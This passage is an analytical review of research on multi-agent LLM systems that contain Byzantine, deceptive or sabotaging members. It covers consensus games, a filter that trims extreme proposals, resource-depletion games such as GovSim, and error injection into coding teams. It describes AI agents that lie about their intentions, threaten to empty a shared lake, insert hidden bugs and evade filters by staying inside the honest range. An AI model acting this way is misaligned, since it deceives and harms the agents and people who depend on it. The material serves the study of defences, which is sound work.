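| 0 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

With four Byzantine agents, one hesitant honest agent is enough to keep the game going. To end it early, while the honest agents still disagree, the four Byzantine agents would have to persuade four honest agents to vote with them. Lowering the voting threshold would make it harder to stall the game but easier to end it before the honest agents agree.

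The Byzantine agents' instructions also favoured stalling, since their voting prompt describes voting to continue as "usually best". Their prompts conflict on whether steering the honest agents to a made-up number counts as a win. Under the main prompt, a Byzantine agent loses if the game stops when all honest agents hold the same number, with no exception for a made-up one. Under the voting prompt, it wins if the honest agents fail to agree on a valid starting number, which would include agreeing on a made-up one. Berdoz and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one Byzantine strategy, so the results don't show that LLM agents are hard to steer.

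Under the game's validity rule, no procedure can fully protect the group against steering. A Byzantine agent can announce a made-up starting number and otherwise behave like an honest one. If all the announced numbers are different, nothing distinguishes the made-up one, and any rule for choosing among them will sometimes pick it.

The honest agents' instructions may also have contributed to the timeouts. In the prompt that warns of Byzantine agents, one passage requires all agents to propose the same number to win, while another requires only the honest agents to do so. An agent that took the stricter version literally would refuse to stop while any Byzantine agent proposed a different number.

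### Discarding the highest and lowest values

If LLM agents don't find a reliable procedure themselves, a program can carry out part of one for them. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Sribalaji Anand and George Pappas (2026) tested this with 15 honest agents running on the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and a growing number of Byzantine agents. The agents again had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50, but they saw only the previous round's proposals and didn't vote. The game ended after a fixed number of rounds. The group succeeded if all honest agents then held the same number, whether or not any had started with it.

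With 15 honest agents, the condition N ≥ 3B + 1 holds for up to seven Byzantine ones. But with six, the LLM agents succeeded in none of 30 games, whether the games lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds. Without any Byzantine agents, their success rate at these lengths was 70 to 90 per cent.

Anand and Pappas then applied a filter from classical consensus theory. In each round, a program removes the B lowest and B highest proposals before an honest agent sees them, where B is the number of Byzantine agents. Suppose two of seven agents are Byzantine. The honest agents propose 20, 22, 25, 27 and 30, and both Byzantine agents propose 50.

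1. In order, the proposals are 20, 22, 25, 27, 30, 50 and 50. Their average is 32, which is higher than any honest proposal.
2. The program removes the two lowest, 20 and 22, and the two highest, both 50.
3. The remaining proposals are 25, 27 and 30, with an average of about 27.

The filter has discarded two honest proposals, but all the remaining values lie within the honest agents' range. They always will if there are at most B liars, because the filter keeps a value above the highest honest proposal only if there are more than B such values, and only liars can propose them.

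The filter also limits the harm if the liars send different numbers to different agents. Suppose they send 50 to one honest agent and 0 to another. The first is left with 25, 27 and 30, as before, and the second with 20, 22 and 25. If each adopts the average of its remaining values, their new values are 5 apart, whereas the most distant honest agents started 10 apart. Repeating the exchange brings them closer together.

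In the experiments, the LLM agents still chose their own numbers after the program removed the extremes. The table shows how often they agreed at three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Each figure comes from ten trials.

| Temperature | Two Byzantine agents, no filter | Two, with filter | Four Byzantine agents, no filter | Four, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
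| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Some of this improvement may have little to do with liars. When Anand and Pappas set the filter to remove six values from each end in a group with no Byzantine agents, success rose from 60 to 100 per cent. The filter left only about three of the 15 proposals, all close together, so the agents had far fewer numbers to choose from. This result also means that a designer who doesn't know the number of liars can set the filter for the largest plausible number.

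The filter continued to work even when there were more Byzantine agents than the theorem allows. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that some adversary could defeat the group. The adversaries in these experiments were much easier to stop because they didn't know the filter existed and pushed towards the two ends of the range, where it cuts. Anand and Pappas note that a Byzantine agent that kept its proposals within the honest range could evade the filter. They also warn that the results based on ten trials are noisy and that the model is very small by current standards.

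The filter made little difference on a sparser network, where each agent hears only from its neighbours. The theory guaranteed success there with up to four Byzantine agents, and within that limit groups without the filter already agreed most of the time.

### Choosing among answers that have no order

A program can sort numbers and discard the extremes, but it can't do this with plans or essays. One alternative is to have agents score each proposal and then combine the scores in a way that a few liars can't control. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which worker agents answer a question separately and evaluator agents score every answer on five criteria. The system then calculates the geometric median of each answer's scores, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Like an ordinary median,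 it moves little when a minority of evaluators give extreme scores. The system selects the answer with the highest combined score.

Many other systems have a leader that proposes one answer for the rest to vote on. A disruptive leader can waste a round, and several such leaders in a row can cause a long delay. DecentLLMs has no leader, and its evaluators took about 221 seconds to agree regardless of how many of them were Byzantine.

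This design assumes that most of the workers and most of the evaluators are honest, and that the honest evaluators can recognise a good answer. It also assumes that messages arrive within a known time and carry digital signatures, and that a broadcasting procedure ensures every agent receives the same messages.

In one example with eight honest evaluators, Jo and Park added dishonest evaluators that gave full marks to a Byzantine worker and zero to everyone else. A correct answer still won with six dishonest evaluators, but the Byzantine worker's answer won with seven, even though honest evaluators were still in the majority. By a calculation from the published scores, a plain average would have withstood five dishonest evaluators in this example, only one fewer than the geometric median.

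The honest evaluators also gave one wrong answer a higher score than two correct ones. The Byzantine answers were easier to judge because they contained advertisements and altered numbers. Plausible wrong answers would be a harder test.

DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 test questions correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for two leader-based voting rules. But Jo and Park estimated the leader-based results without running those systems, by assuming how good the leader's answer would be relative to the others.

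Another approach gives more weight to agents that are confident in their answers. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that LLM groups can tolerate six malicious agents out of seven, far more than the classical limit. But they used only ten questions per task, which they chose because strong models usually got them right and weak models didn't, and the malicious agents were mostly weaker models. The questions had correct answers that a capable agent could work out alone, whereas in the number game one number is better than another only because of what the other agents choose. The result therefore doesn't contradict the theorem.

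Weighting answers by reported confidence fails if a liar can claim to be certain. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested this with adversaries that gave a weak model's answers and always reported full confidence. In a group of seven with one adversary, the accuracy of the four strongest honest agents on 30 commonsense questions fell from 85 to 17 per cent. In another test, on competition mathematics, four honest agents running on a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, faced three adversaries, and their accuracy fell from 100 to 10 per cent.

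Lee and colleagues propose that each agent score the others' answers itself. The agent then discards up to a fixed number of the lowest-scoring answers, if they score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. With this method, the accuracy of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents fell only from 100 to 93 per cent. They would still have done better by ignoring the other agents, since they had all the answers right before they communicated. With seven agents and six rounds, the method takes 91 model calls per question, compared with 7 if each agent answers alone.

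Agents that can't solve the problem themselves benefit more from communication, but they may also be worse at judging the answers they receive. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent could reject its neighbours' correct answers and stay wrong. They tested only one kind of adversary, in groups of seven and nine agents.

### Trust based on evidence outside the messages

A group can tolerate more liars if its members have evidence about one another besides the content of their messages. *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* (Yemini, Nedić and colleagues, 2021) studies groups, such as teams of robots, whose members can learn something about a sender from its wireless signal. For example, if one robot pretends to be several, the signals of its false identities all come from the same direction.

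Each message comes with a trust value between 0 and 1, which averages above one half for honest senders and below it for malicious ones. A single value can be misleading, so each agent keeps a running total for every neighbour, adding each message's trust value minus one half. It listens only to neighbours whose total isn't negative. The errors tend to cancel out over time. If an honest neighbour's trust values average 0.6, the chance of wrongly excluding it is at most 13.5 per cent after 100 messages and less than 0.005 per cent after 500.

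Yemini and colleagues prove that honest agents can reach agreement in this way even when the number of malicious agents exceeds half of the network's connectivity, the classical limit for sparse networks. Connectivity here is the number of separate paths between agents. The honest agents can also observe the others before they start to exchange values. Observing for longer reduces the malicious agents' influence on the result but delays the decision.

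The proof assumes that the honest agents would stay connected to one another if the malicious ones were removed. It also assumes that the trust values are informative on average, independent of one another, and equally reliable throughout. Yemini and colleagues note that the classical limits are hard to get around in purely digital systems, where members can check data only against other data. LLM agents that exchange only text are in this position. If they judged a sender by its past messages, a liar could tell the truth until the others trusted it and then start lying, so the trust values would not be equally reliable throughout.

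## Exhaustion of a shared resource

Overfishing a lake leaves a group with fewer fish when it tries again, whereas a group that fails to agree on a number loses only time. Each month's catch determines how many fish remain to breed, so one member's greed keeps reducing the group's supply long afterward. If the stock falls far enough, it can't recover however little the others catch.

### How a small excess empties a lake

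Suppose four agents share a full GovSim lake, which holds 100 tons of fish. Three of them take 10 tons a month each and the fourth takes 25. Their total of 55 tons is only 5 more than a full lake can replace, but under GovSim's rules they empty the lake in the fourth month. After the first month's catch, the remaining 45 tons double to 90. The same catch and doubling leave 70 tons after the second month and 30 after the third, which is less than the agents want to take.

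| Month | Stock at the start | Catch that keeps the stock level | Left for the other three if one takes 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 25 (8.3 each) |
| 2 | 90 | 45 | 20 (6.7 each) |
| 3 | 70 | 35 | 10 (3.3 each) |
| 4 | 30 | 15 | Nothing |

Overfishing does growing damage because the missing fish can't breed. If a group catches e tons over the limit every month, the shortfall grows by e and then doubles each month, so the stock is 2e tons below full after one month, 6e after two and 14e after three. Even a total catch of 51 tons a month, one ton over the limit, empties the lake in the sixth month.

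The other three agents can save the lake by catching less to offset the greedy one's catch. If they start in the first month, they must cut their catches to about 8.3 tons each. (GovSim uses whole tons, so they might take 8, 8 and 9.) If they wait until the third month, they can take only 3.3 tons each, and that only keeps the stock at 70. By the fourth month, they can't save the lake even if all three stop fishing, because the greedy agent's 25 tons leave 5, which double to 10, and it takes those the next month.

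If all four agents share the sustainable catch equally, each lands 150 tons over a full year. If one agent is greedy and the other three cut their catch from the start to keep the total sustainable, the greedy agent lands 300 tons and the others land 100 each. If the three don't cut back, the greedy agent lands about 83 tons and the others about 37 each before the lake is empty. The greedy agent therefore gains only if the others cut back, and the others lose even more if they don't.

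### What survival, catch and overuse measure

Piatti and colleagues use a set of measures for the fishery because they think no single number can describe the state of such a game:

- **Survival time** is the number of months the stock lasts, up to 12. The example above scores 4.
- **Survival rate** is the share of runs in which the stock lasts all 12 months.
- **Total gain** is what an agent catches over the whole run. A related measure, efficiency, divides the group's total by the 600 tons that a full lake can yield in a year. The group in the example lands 195 tons, so its efficiency is 32.5 per cent.
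- **Overuse** is the share of catches that exceed the sustainable limit.

The survival measures don't show how much more fish a group could safely have caught. Groups of GPT-4 Turbo agents and groups of GPT-4o agents each completed five fishery runs, and the fish population lasted 12 months in every run. But the GPT-4 Turbo agents caught an average of 109 tons each out of a possible 120, while the GPT-4o agents caught only 71.

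Overuse can point to the wrong agents. Suppose each agent's limit is an equal share of the sustainable catch. In the first two months of the example, only the greedy agent exceeds it. By the third month, the equal share has fallen to 8.75 tons, so the three agents that still take 10 count as overusers too. If catches count as the agents request them, 10 of the 16 exceed the limit over the four months, and six of those 10 come from agents that never raised their catch. (The formula that Piatti and colleagues print compares one agent's catch with the whole group's limit, so an agent could take 50 tons from a full lake without overusing it. One of their prompts instead treats the limit as 10 units per agent, which is probably what they meant.)

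Piatti and colleagues also tested how a selfish newcomer affects an established group. Four GPT-4o agents managed the resource for three months, and then a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and not care about the others. The survival rate was 33.3 per cent, compared with 53.3 per cent for ordinary groups. Average survival time was 6.6 months instead of 9.3, and average gain was 34.8 units instead of 66.0. The difference in survival rate amounts to three runs out of 15, with five runs in each of GovSim's three versions.

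The newcomer hadn't seen the earlier months, so ignorance may have caused part of the harm. In one run, it took a large catch when it arrived, and the other four then persuaded it to take less.

### Six ways to be uncooperative

Kulshreshtha and colleagues tested a wider range of behavior. They took six uncooperative strategies from game theory and gave one agent in each group a plan for following one of them.

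| Strategy | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Greedy exploitation | Takes far more than its share every month |
| Strategic deception | Makes promises that sound cooperative while planning to break them |
| Threat | Demands a large catch and threatens to empty the lake if anyone objects |
| Punishment | Cooperates until another agent takes too much, then harms the group even at a cost to itself |
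| First-mover advantage | Takes a large catch early, so that the others have to accept what remains |
| Panic buying | Overfishes because it fears that the others are about to |

A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prepared the plans in four steps:

1. It wrote five plans for the whole game, each with a catch and a message for every month.
2. It rejected plans that broke the game's rules or didn't fit the strategy.
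3. It scored the rest on how well they fitted the strategy, how much they would earn, how hard they would be to detect and how persuasive their messages were. It kept the plan with the highest average.
4. After each month of play, it adjusted the rest of the plan to what had happened.

A strong model coached the uncooperative agent throughout, while the honest agents had no such help. The results therefore better reflect what a well-prepared saboteur can do than what happens when an ordinary agent turns selfish.

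Some of the strategies also serve the agent's own interest less than their names suggest. The instructions for greedy exploitation include emptying the resource as quickly as possible, which is closer to a malicious goal. In the highest-scoring greedy plan, the agent announces that it will take 25 tons a month and is forecast to earn 145 tons before the lake is empty in month 7. An equal share of the sustainable catch in a group of four would have earned it 150 tons. Even the forecast of 145 is optimistic, because the lake lasts until month 7 only if the other agents cut back.

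The punishing agent, however, may never do any harm. In one plan, it takes 6 to 8 tons a month and warns the others that it will take 40 tons every month once anyone exceeds 8. If the others stay within 8 tons, it never carries out the threat.

Three annotators checked 30 fishery runs, five of each kind, and found that the agents followed their intended strategies in 29. The paper's text lists the one failure under panic buying, but its table has it under strategic deception. The annotators knew which strategy to look for, and Kulshreshtha and colleagues don't report how often annotators would have seen the same strategy in an ordinary group.

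### Results by model

Cooperative groups were perfectly stable for 12 rounds with only two of the six models, though Kulshreshtha and colleagues' summary describes cooperative groups in general this way. The summary also says that any uncooperative strategy could cause collapse within one to seven rounds. The table shows each measure without and with an uncooperative agent, averaged over all six strategies.

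| Model | Survival rate | Survival time (months) | Gain per agent | Overuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% → 20% | 12.0 → 6.0 | 120.0 → 55.1 | 0% → 17.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% → 0% | 12.0 → 5.2 | 120.0 → 47.7 | 0% → 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% → 0% | 10.0 → 3.5 | 58.0 → 32.5 | 8.3% → 62.9% |
| Mistral Large | 33% → 20% | 6.7 → 4.6 | 62.3 → 20.2 | 24.4% → 31.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% → 0% | 8.0 → 2.0 | 51.4 → 22.7 | 34.0% → 76.7% |
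| Mistral 7B | 0% → 0% | 1.0 → 1.0 | 20.0 → 20.0 | 43.0% → 80.0% |

The two GPT models give the clearest evidence of harm, because their groups never collapsed without an uncooperative agent. The Mistral 7B groups collapsed in the first month with or without one, so their survival times don't measure the harm such an agent does. Their overuse still nearly doubled when the agent was present. According to the paper's text, survival times fell by 50 to 83 per cent across models, but the falls in its table range from zero to 75 per cent.

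GPT-5-mini's average survival time was 6.0 months. One run in five lasted the full 12 months, so the others must have averaged 4.5 months.

The number of agents is also in doubt. The stated number is four, but if four agents empty a stock of 100 units in the first month, they get about 25 each. The reported figure for Mistral 7B is 20.0 units, which is what five agents would each get.

### Why the lake lasts longer with a liar

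In fishery runs with GPT-4.1-mini, greedy exploitation and first-mover advantage emptied the lake fastest. Threats and panic buying took longer, and strategic deception took longer still. Kulshreshtha and colleagues suggest that the group survives longer under deception because a deceiver's approach is subtler. They call deception the longest-lasting of the uncooperative strategies, but then describe punishment as the most stable.

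GovSim's moderator normally announces every catch, so a deceiver that wants the others to keep believing it has to take roughly what it promised, at least for a while. That restraint leaves more fish to breed.

Suppose a deceiver in a group of four takes 10 tons a month for the first six months, as promised, and then takes 25, while the others take 10 throughout. The lake is full when the deceiver starts taking more, and it lasts until month 10. With an openly greedy agent, it lasts only until month 4. The delay increases everyone's catch. The deceiver catches about 143 tons rather than 83, and the others catch about 97 each rather than 37.

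A more careful deceiver might never damage the stock. If the other three agents keep to 10 tons each, it can promise 10 and take 20 every month, and the lake will still refill fully each time. Survival time and survival rate would be perfect, even though the agent had broken its promise 12 times.

The experiment doesn't show that lying is less harmful than open greed, because the strategies differed in how much the agent took and when, as well as in what it said. For the same catch, a lie keeps the other agents from reducing their own catches to compensate. Isolating the effect of the lie would require two agents with the same schedule of catches, only one of which announces it truthfully.

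### What a single health score hides

Kulshreshtha and colleagues combine their five measures into one score for system health. They divide survival time, survival rate and gain by their maximum values, subtract inequality and overuse from 1, and average the five results on a scale from 0 to 100. For GPT-5-mini with an uncooperative agent, this works out as follows:

- Survival time is 6.0 ÷ 12 = 0.50.
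- Survival rate is 0.20.
- Gain is 55.1 ÷ 120 = 0.46.
- Inequality is 0.2, which gives 0.80.
- Overuse is 17.4 per cent, which gives 0.83.

The average is 0.56, or a score of about 56, but the score in the table is 23.2. The last two components alone contribute more than 32 points, so the formula can't produce 23.2 for this row, whatever maximum values are used.

The other rows don't match either, except for the two perfect scores of 100.

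| Model, with an uncooperative agent | Printed score | Score by the stated formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.2 | 55.7 |
| Mistral Large | 32.4 | 47.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 16.6 | 43.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 18.2 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.8 | 26.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.0 | 25.2 |

Mistral 7B is the healthiest of these groups by the printed scores, although its resource collapsed in the first month of every run. When the scores are calculated with the stated formula instead, Mistral 7B ranks last, and GPT-5-mini's loss of health falls from 77 points to 44.

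Several of the study's other findings depend on the same score. The study reports that the score falls to 51.1 when the uncooperative agent uses a plan that nobody has checked or refined, and to 16.1 with the full planning method, and that threats lower it from 100 to 20 in the fishery. The direction of these effects is plausible, but their size is unreliable until it is clear how the score is calculated.

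The average can mislead even when it is calculated correctly. Three of its five components depend on how long the resource lasts, so the score largely counts the same thing three times. Another component rewards equal shares, however small. If five agents empty the lake in the first month and each gets 20 tons, they earn 20 health points for sharing equally.

However, the score falls only slightly when agents waste a large amount of fish. The formula gives GPT-4 Turbo about 98 and GPT-4o about 91 for the fishery runs by Piatti and colleagues, although the GPT-4o agents caught a third less fish.

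### Measuring the fall and the recovery

*Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that, unlike those above, distinguishes a group that recovers from a shock from one that continues to decline. The paper defines cooperative resilience as a group's ability to anticipate, prepare for, resist, recover from and transform under events that threaten its members' joint welfare.

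To calculate it, they run the same group with and without a disruption and record a measure of welfare, such as the remaining stock, at every step. They then compare the two curves in two periods. The fall runs from the disruption to the lowest point, and the recovery runs from there to a chosen end point. If the disruption comes at time t, the fall lasts a and the recovery lasts b, the score is

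(t + F × a + G × b) ÷ (t + a + b),

where F is the group's result during the fall as a share of its undisturbed result, and G is the same share during the recovery. A score of 1 means that the disruption made no difference.

Suppose a greedy agent joins a group after month 2. The stock falls for three months, averaging 60 per cent of its normal level. If it averages 90 per cent for the remaining seven months, the score is (2 + 1.8 + 6.3) ÷ 12, or 0.84. If the group doesn't recover and the stock averages 40 per cent over those seven months, the score is 0.55.

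The score treats the time before the disruption as perfect performance, so a later disruption looks milder. A group that runs at half its normal level from the disruption to the end of the year scores 0.58 if the disruption comes after month 2, and 0.83 if it comes after month 8. Scores are therefore comparable only when the disruptions happen at similar times.

If there are several disruptions, the calculation rewards improvement from one to the next. It takes the average of two successive scores and multiplies it by 1 plus the change between them, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. A group that scores 0.6 and then 0.8 gets 0.84 overall, while one that scores 0.8 and then 0.6 gets 0.56.

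Finally, the method combines different measures of welfare with a harmonic mean, which a single low value pulls down sharply. Four scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.8 but a harmonic mean of 0.5. If a group shares its apples equally while destroying its orchard, the equal sharing therefore masks the destruction less than it does in the health score.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues simulated an orchard in which apples grow back faster when more of them remain on a tree, and a tree dies when an agent takes its last apple. Two bots that harvested without restraint joined the group temporarily. The longer they stayed, the lower the group's resilience was. Groups of GPT-4 agents scored higher on resilience than groups of agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error). The reinforcement-learning agents kept harvesting at the same pace after the bots left, while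 the GPT-4 agents seemed to adapt.

In other trials, where apples simply disappeared, the trained agents generally did better. An advantage against disruptive members therefore doesn't mean an agent can cope with scarcity in general.

These scores compare each group with its own undisturbed result. A group that harvests carelessly even when undisturbed has less to lose, so it can appear resilient without managing the orchard well.

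### People and language models in the same orchard

Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, replaced the separate baselines with a common one to compare different kinds of group more fairly. This baseline was the median of four typical undisturbed values, one each for groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents, with and without the ability to communicate.

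A bot overharvested throughout every game. Apples also disappeared once, twice or three times, with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 for each apple, which made nine levels of difficulty. People sent short voice messages, and the GPT-4 agents sent text messages of up to 50 words.

The human groups were more resilient than the GPT-4 groups, and their scores stayed high as conditions became harder. Communication helped the human groups only slightly. Without communication, the GPT-4 groups' resilience fell sharply as difficulty increased. Exchanging messages improved their resilience at every difficulty level but didn't prevent a steep drop when apple losses were both frequent and severe.

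Both kinds of group seem to have harvested at similar rates. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues think the difference came from the last apple on a tree, which people tended to leave and the GPT-4 agents tended to take. This would be consistent with how a commons works, since taking the last unit prevents all future growth.

The human groups also played a version four times as long with slower regrowth. When they could communicate, they scored at least 0.79 at every level of difficulty, and about 60 per cent of the trees survived. The GPT-4 groups didn't play this version because they had already exhausted the orchard in the short one.

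Several differences between the groups make it hard to attribute the gap to cooperation alone. People saw the orchard on a screen, while the GPT-4 agents read a written description of it. Both played the levels in order of difficulty, so the stable human scores may partly reflect practice. And the bot was always there, so the scores don't separate its effect from that of the disappearing apples. GPT-4 is also far behind current models. (The formula in the later study, as printed, multiplies by the length of each period twice, so even an undisturbed group wouldn't generally score 1. The earlier version doesn't have this problem.)

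People and GPT-4 agents both used most of their messages to describe the orchard and few to make or check agreements. To restrain an overharvester, a group also needs some way to ensure that overharvesting has consequences later.

### Reputation and its limits

One way to counter the collapse of cooperation is to let agents remember how others behaved and choose their partners accordingly. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a system called RepuNet that does this. After each encounter, an agent writes a short assessment of its partner and gives it a score from −1 to 1. The agent also assesses itself, can share its opinion of the partner as gossip, and decides whether to keep or cut its link to the partner.

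Groups of 20 GPT-4o mini agents, some inclined to help the group and others to help themselves, played three games, with five runs of each. The first was the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the second, agents decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, one agent invested money with another, which could honour or break their agreement on how to divide the proceeds. The table shows the average rate of cooperation in the last five rounds.

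| Version of the system | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Most of the improvement came from the agents' records of their own encounters. Gossip added only 2 to 4 percentage points. According to the text, cooperation fell below 20 per cent without reputation, but in the table this happened only when gossip was also missing.

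Ren and colleagues found that agents with good reputations formed close groups and cut off those that exploited others. This works in a game between pairs, because an agent that nobody will play with can't exploit anyone. Refusing to speak to an overfisher doesn't by itself protect a shared lake, because the overfisher can still take 25 tons from the same stock. A bad reputation protects a commons only if the group can also limit the agent's catch or keep it off the lake. Ren and colleagues didn't test a shared stock.

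They also didn't test an agent that deliberately builds a good reputation. In the energy-saving game, about 90 per cent of the gossip was positive, which suggests that the agents were slow to warn one another. The deceiver that takes 10 tons for six months would have an excellent reputation when it began to take 25. The others would then have three months to notice, change their opinion and act before the lake could no longer recover.

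## Failure of joint work

An overfisher harms its group by what it takes, but a bad member of a task team harms it by what it hands over. Suppose a coder gives its team a program with a hidden error. The error can reach the final result in three ways:

- **Nobody checks it.** The next agent assumes that the program is correct and builds on it.
- **It survives discussion.** Another agent has doubts, but the coder talks it round.
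- **It wins the final decision.** The team votes on several programs, or one agent picks among them, and the faulty one wins.

Majority voting gives a team only limited protection against a deceptive agent. If three agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If a liar that always votes for the wrong answer replaces one of them, the majority is right only when both honest agents are, which happens 64 per cent of the time, less often than one honest agent working alone. If the liar also talks one of the two out of a correct answer in a quarter of those cases, the figure falls to 48 per cent. Without such persuasion, a larger team does better, and four honest agents with one liar are right 82 per cent of the time.

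### How often honest teams fail

Teams of LLM agents also fail when every member is honest. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of attacks on four-agent teams in education, law, finance, healthcare and news, with 100 harmless tasks for comparison. With GPT-4o and the AutoGen software, teams completed 79 per cent of the harmless tasks when a central agent directed the work, 49 per cent when the agents took fixed turns, and 44 per cent when each agent chose which agent went next. With CrewAI software, teams completed 79 per cent with a central agent and 85 per cent without one.

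Honest GPT-4o teams failed at between 15 and 56 per cent of the tasks, depending on how their designers had connected the agents. Failures that arise when agents work at cross purposes or coordinate badly belong in the baseline. Kavathekar and colleagues cite earlier work on such failures by Mert Cemri and others.

### Inserting errors into six teams

Huang and colleagues made one member of each of their six teams faulty, using two methods. In the first, a language model rewrites the agent's instructions so that it does its usual job but adds errors that are hard to notice. In the second, a program intercepts the agent's messages and has a language model replace some lines with wrong ones. The second method allows exact control, and by default it corrupts a fifth of the lines in every message the agent sends. In the main experiments, the faulty agent was always one that does the work itself,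 such as the coder, and the other agents had no warning.

The table averages the results over both methods and over teams running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

| Structure | Score without a faulty agent | Score with one | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 61.4 | 37.7 | 23.7 | 39% |
| Flat | 60.9 | 50.4 | 10.5 | 17% |
| Hierarchical | 60.4 | 54.9 | 5.5 | 9% |

(The paper's summary gives the losses of 23.7, 10.5 and 5.5 as percentages, but they are points on a 100-point scale. The relative losses are calculated from its tables.)

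Huang and colleagues think hierarchical teams did best because the agent at the top sees several answers to the same question, so it can reject a bad one. In a linear team, each agent usually sees only what the previous one passes on. But the programming scores of the six GPT-3.5 teams whose messages the program corrupted suggest that the number of answers may matter more than the hierarchy.

| Team | Structure | Without errors | With errors | Loss in points |
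|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 76.2 | 40.9 | 35.3 |
| MetaGPT | Linear | 50.0 | 26.8 | 23.2 |
| Camel | Flat | 62.2 | 29.3 | 32.9 |
| SPP | Flat | 65.2 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 72.6 | 49.4 | 23.2 |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 62.2 | 53.7 | 8.5 |

AgentVerse lost as many points as MetaGPT, a linear team, although it started from a higher score. Only MAD lost little. In MAD, two debaters answer the same question and a judge compares their answers, so an honest answer is always available. With only two teams per structure, the effect of the hierarchy is hard to separate from the effect of having a second answer.

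A faulty agent lowered scores most in programming, by an average of 22.6 points, compared with 9.9 in arithmetic, 5.4 in comparing chatbot answers and 4.7 in translation. One wrong line can make a whole program fail, while a translation with one poor phrase may still score well.

Corrupting more messages did more harm than putting more errors in each one. When the program corrupted a fifth of the agent's messages and a fifth of the lines in each, the average programming score was 60.6. Tripling the share of corrupted messages lowered the score to 47.5, while tripling the share of wrong lines lowered it only to 53.8. The other agents notice errors more easily when a message is full of them, and then ask for a correction.

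The agents also trusted descriptions of code more than the code itself. One team noticed a bug but approved the same bug when a comment beside it falsely marked it as fixed. Such comments misled all six teams.

Inserted errors occasionally improved the result. In one conversation between the two Camel agents, the second agent noticed an inserted error and asked for a correction. The coder then fixed an older error as well. An obvious error can therefore prompt a check that was already needed.

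On average, one faulty agent lowered a team's score by more than teamwork had raised it. A single GPT-4o agent scored 60.5 and an honest team 65.8, but a team with one faulty member scored 50.3 or 57.2, depending on the method used to corrupt it. A team is still the safer choice for someone who can't rule out a faulty agent. When Huang and colleagues corrupted a lone GPT-3.5 agent, its score fell from 48.0 to 21.7 with one method and 31.7 with the other, while GPT-3.5 teams with one faulty member scored between 43 and 44.

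### Agents that check the work

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. The Challenger adds text to every agent's instructions that encourages it to question the work it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads all messages and corrects them. The table shows the programming scores of the Self-collaboration team, made up of an analyst, a coder and a tester.

| Faulty agent | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
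|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Coder with rewritten instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Coder with corrupted messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

With both remedies, the team recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 points it had lost because of the coder with rewritten instructions. That is 96.4 per cent of the lost performance, though the paper's summary describes it as the share of errors recovered. The Challenger alone, which adds no agent, recovered more than 80 per cent of the loss with either kind of fault. The other members could evidently find many of the errors, but looking for them wasn't part of their original instructions.

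More discussion does not replace checking. After the program inserted errors, Camel's failed conversations lasted 11.6 rounds on average, compared with 8.9 for its successful ones, so the agents spent longer on the hard problems without solving them.

A check outside the conversation can be very reliable, but only for certain errors. Self-collaboration runs its programs through a compiler, which rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language. Such errors lowered its score only from 76.2 to 75.6, while errors that left the code valid but made it do the wrong thing lowered it to 40.9.

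The Inspector also creates a risk, because it can rewrite every message and so has more power than the coder it supervises. Huang and colleagues tested only an honest Inspector.

### Members that hide their intention

An agent can damage a team without making errors as obvious as a broken program. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied malicious agents whose messages all look cooperative. Such an agent might argue for an inferior but defensible answer, present false claims as accepted facts, shift the discussion to a different question, or prolong it by raising needless concerns.

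The groups ran on GPT-4o-mini and had one of three structures. In decentralised groups, the members discuss the task as equals and then vote. In centralised groups, a coordinator hands out parts of the task and a validator checks the result. In layered groups, an analyst at the top divides the problem, specialists solve the parts, and a validator at the bottom combines and checks their solutions. Groups of each structure answered 100 questions from each of six datasets: two of multiple-choice questions, two of arithmetic, one of programming and one of biography writing. Xie and colleagues placed the malicious agent at random.

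The table averages the accuracy in their results over the six datasets.

| What the malicious agent does | Decentralised | Centralised | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
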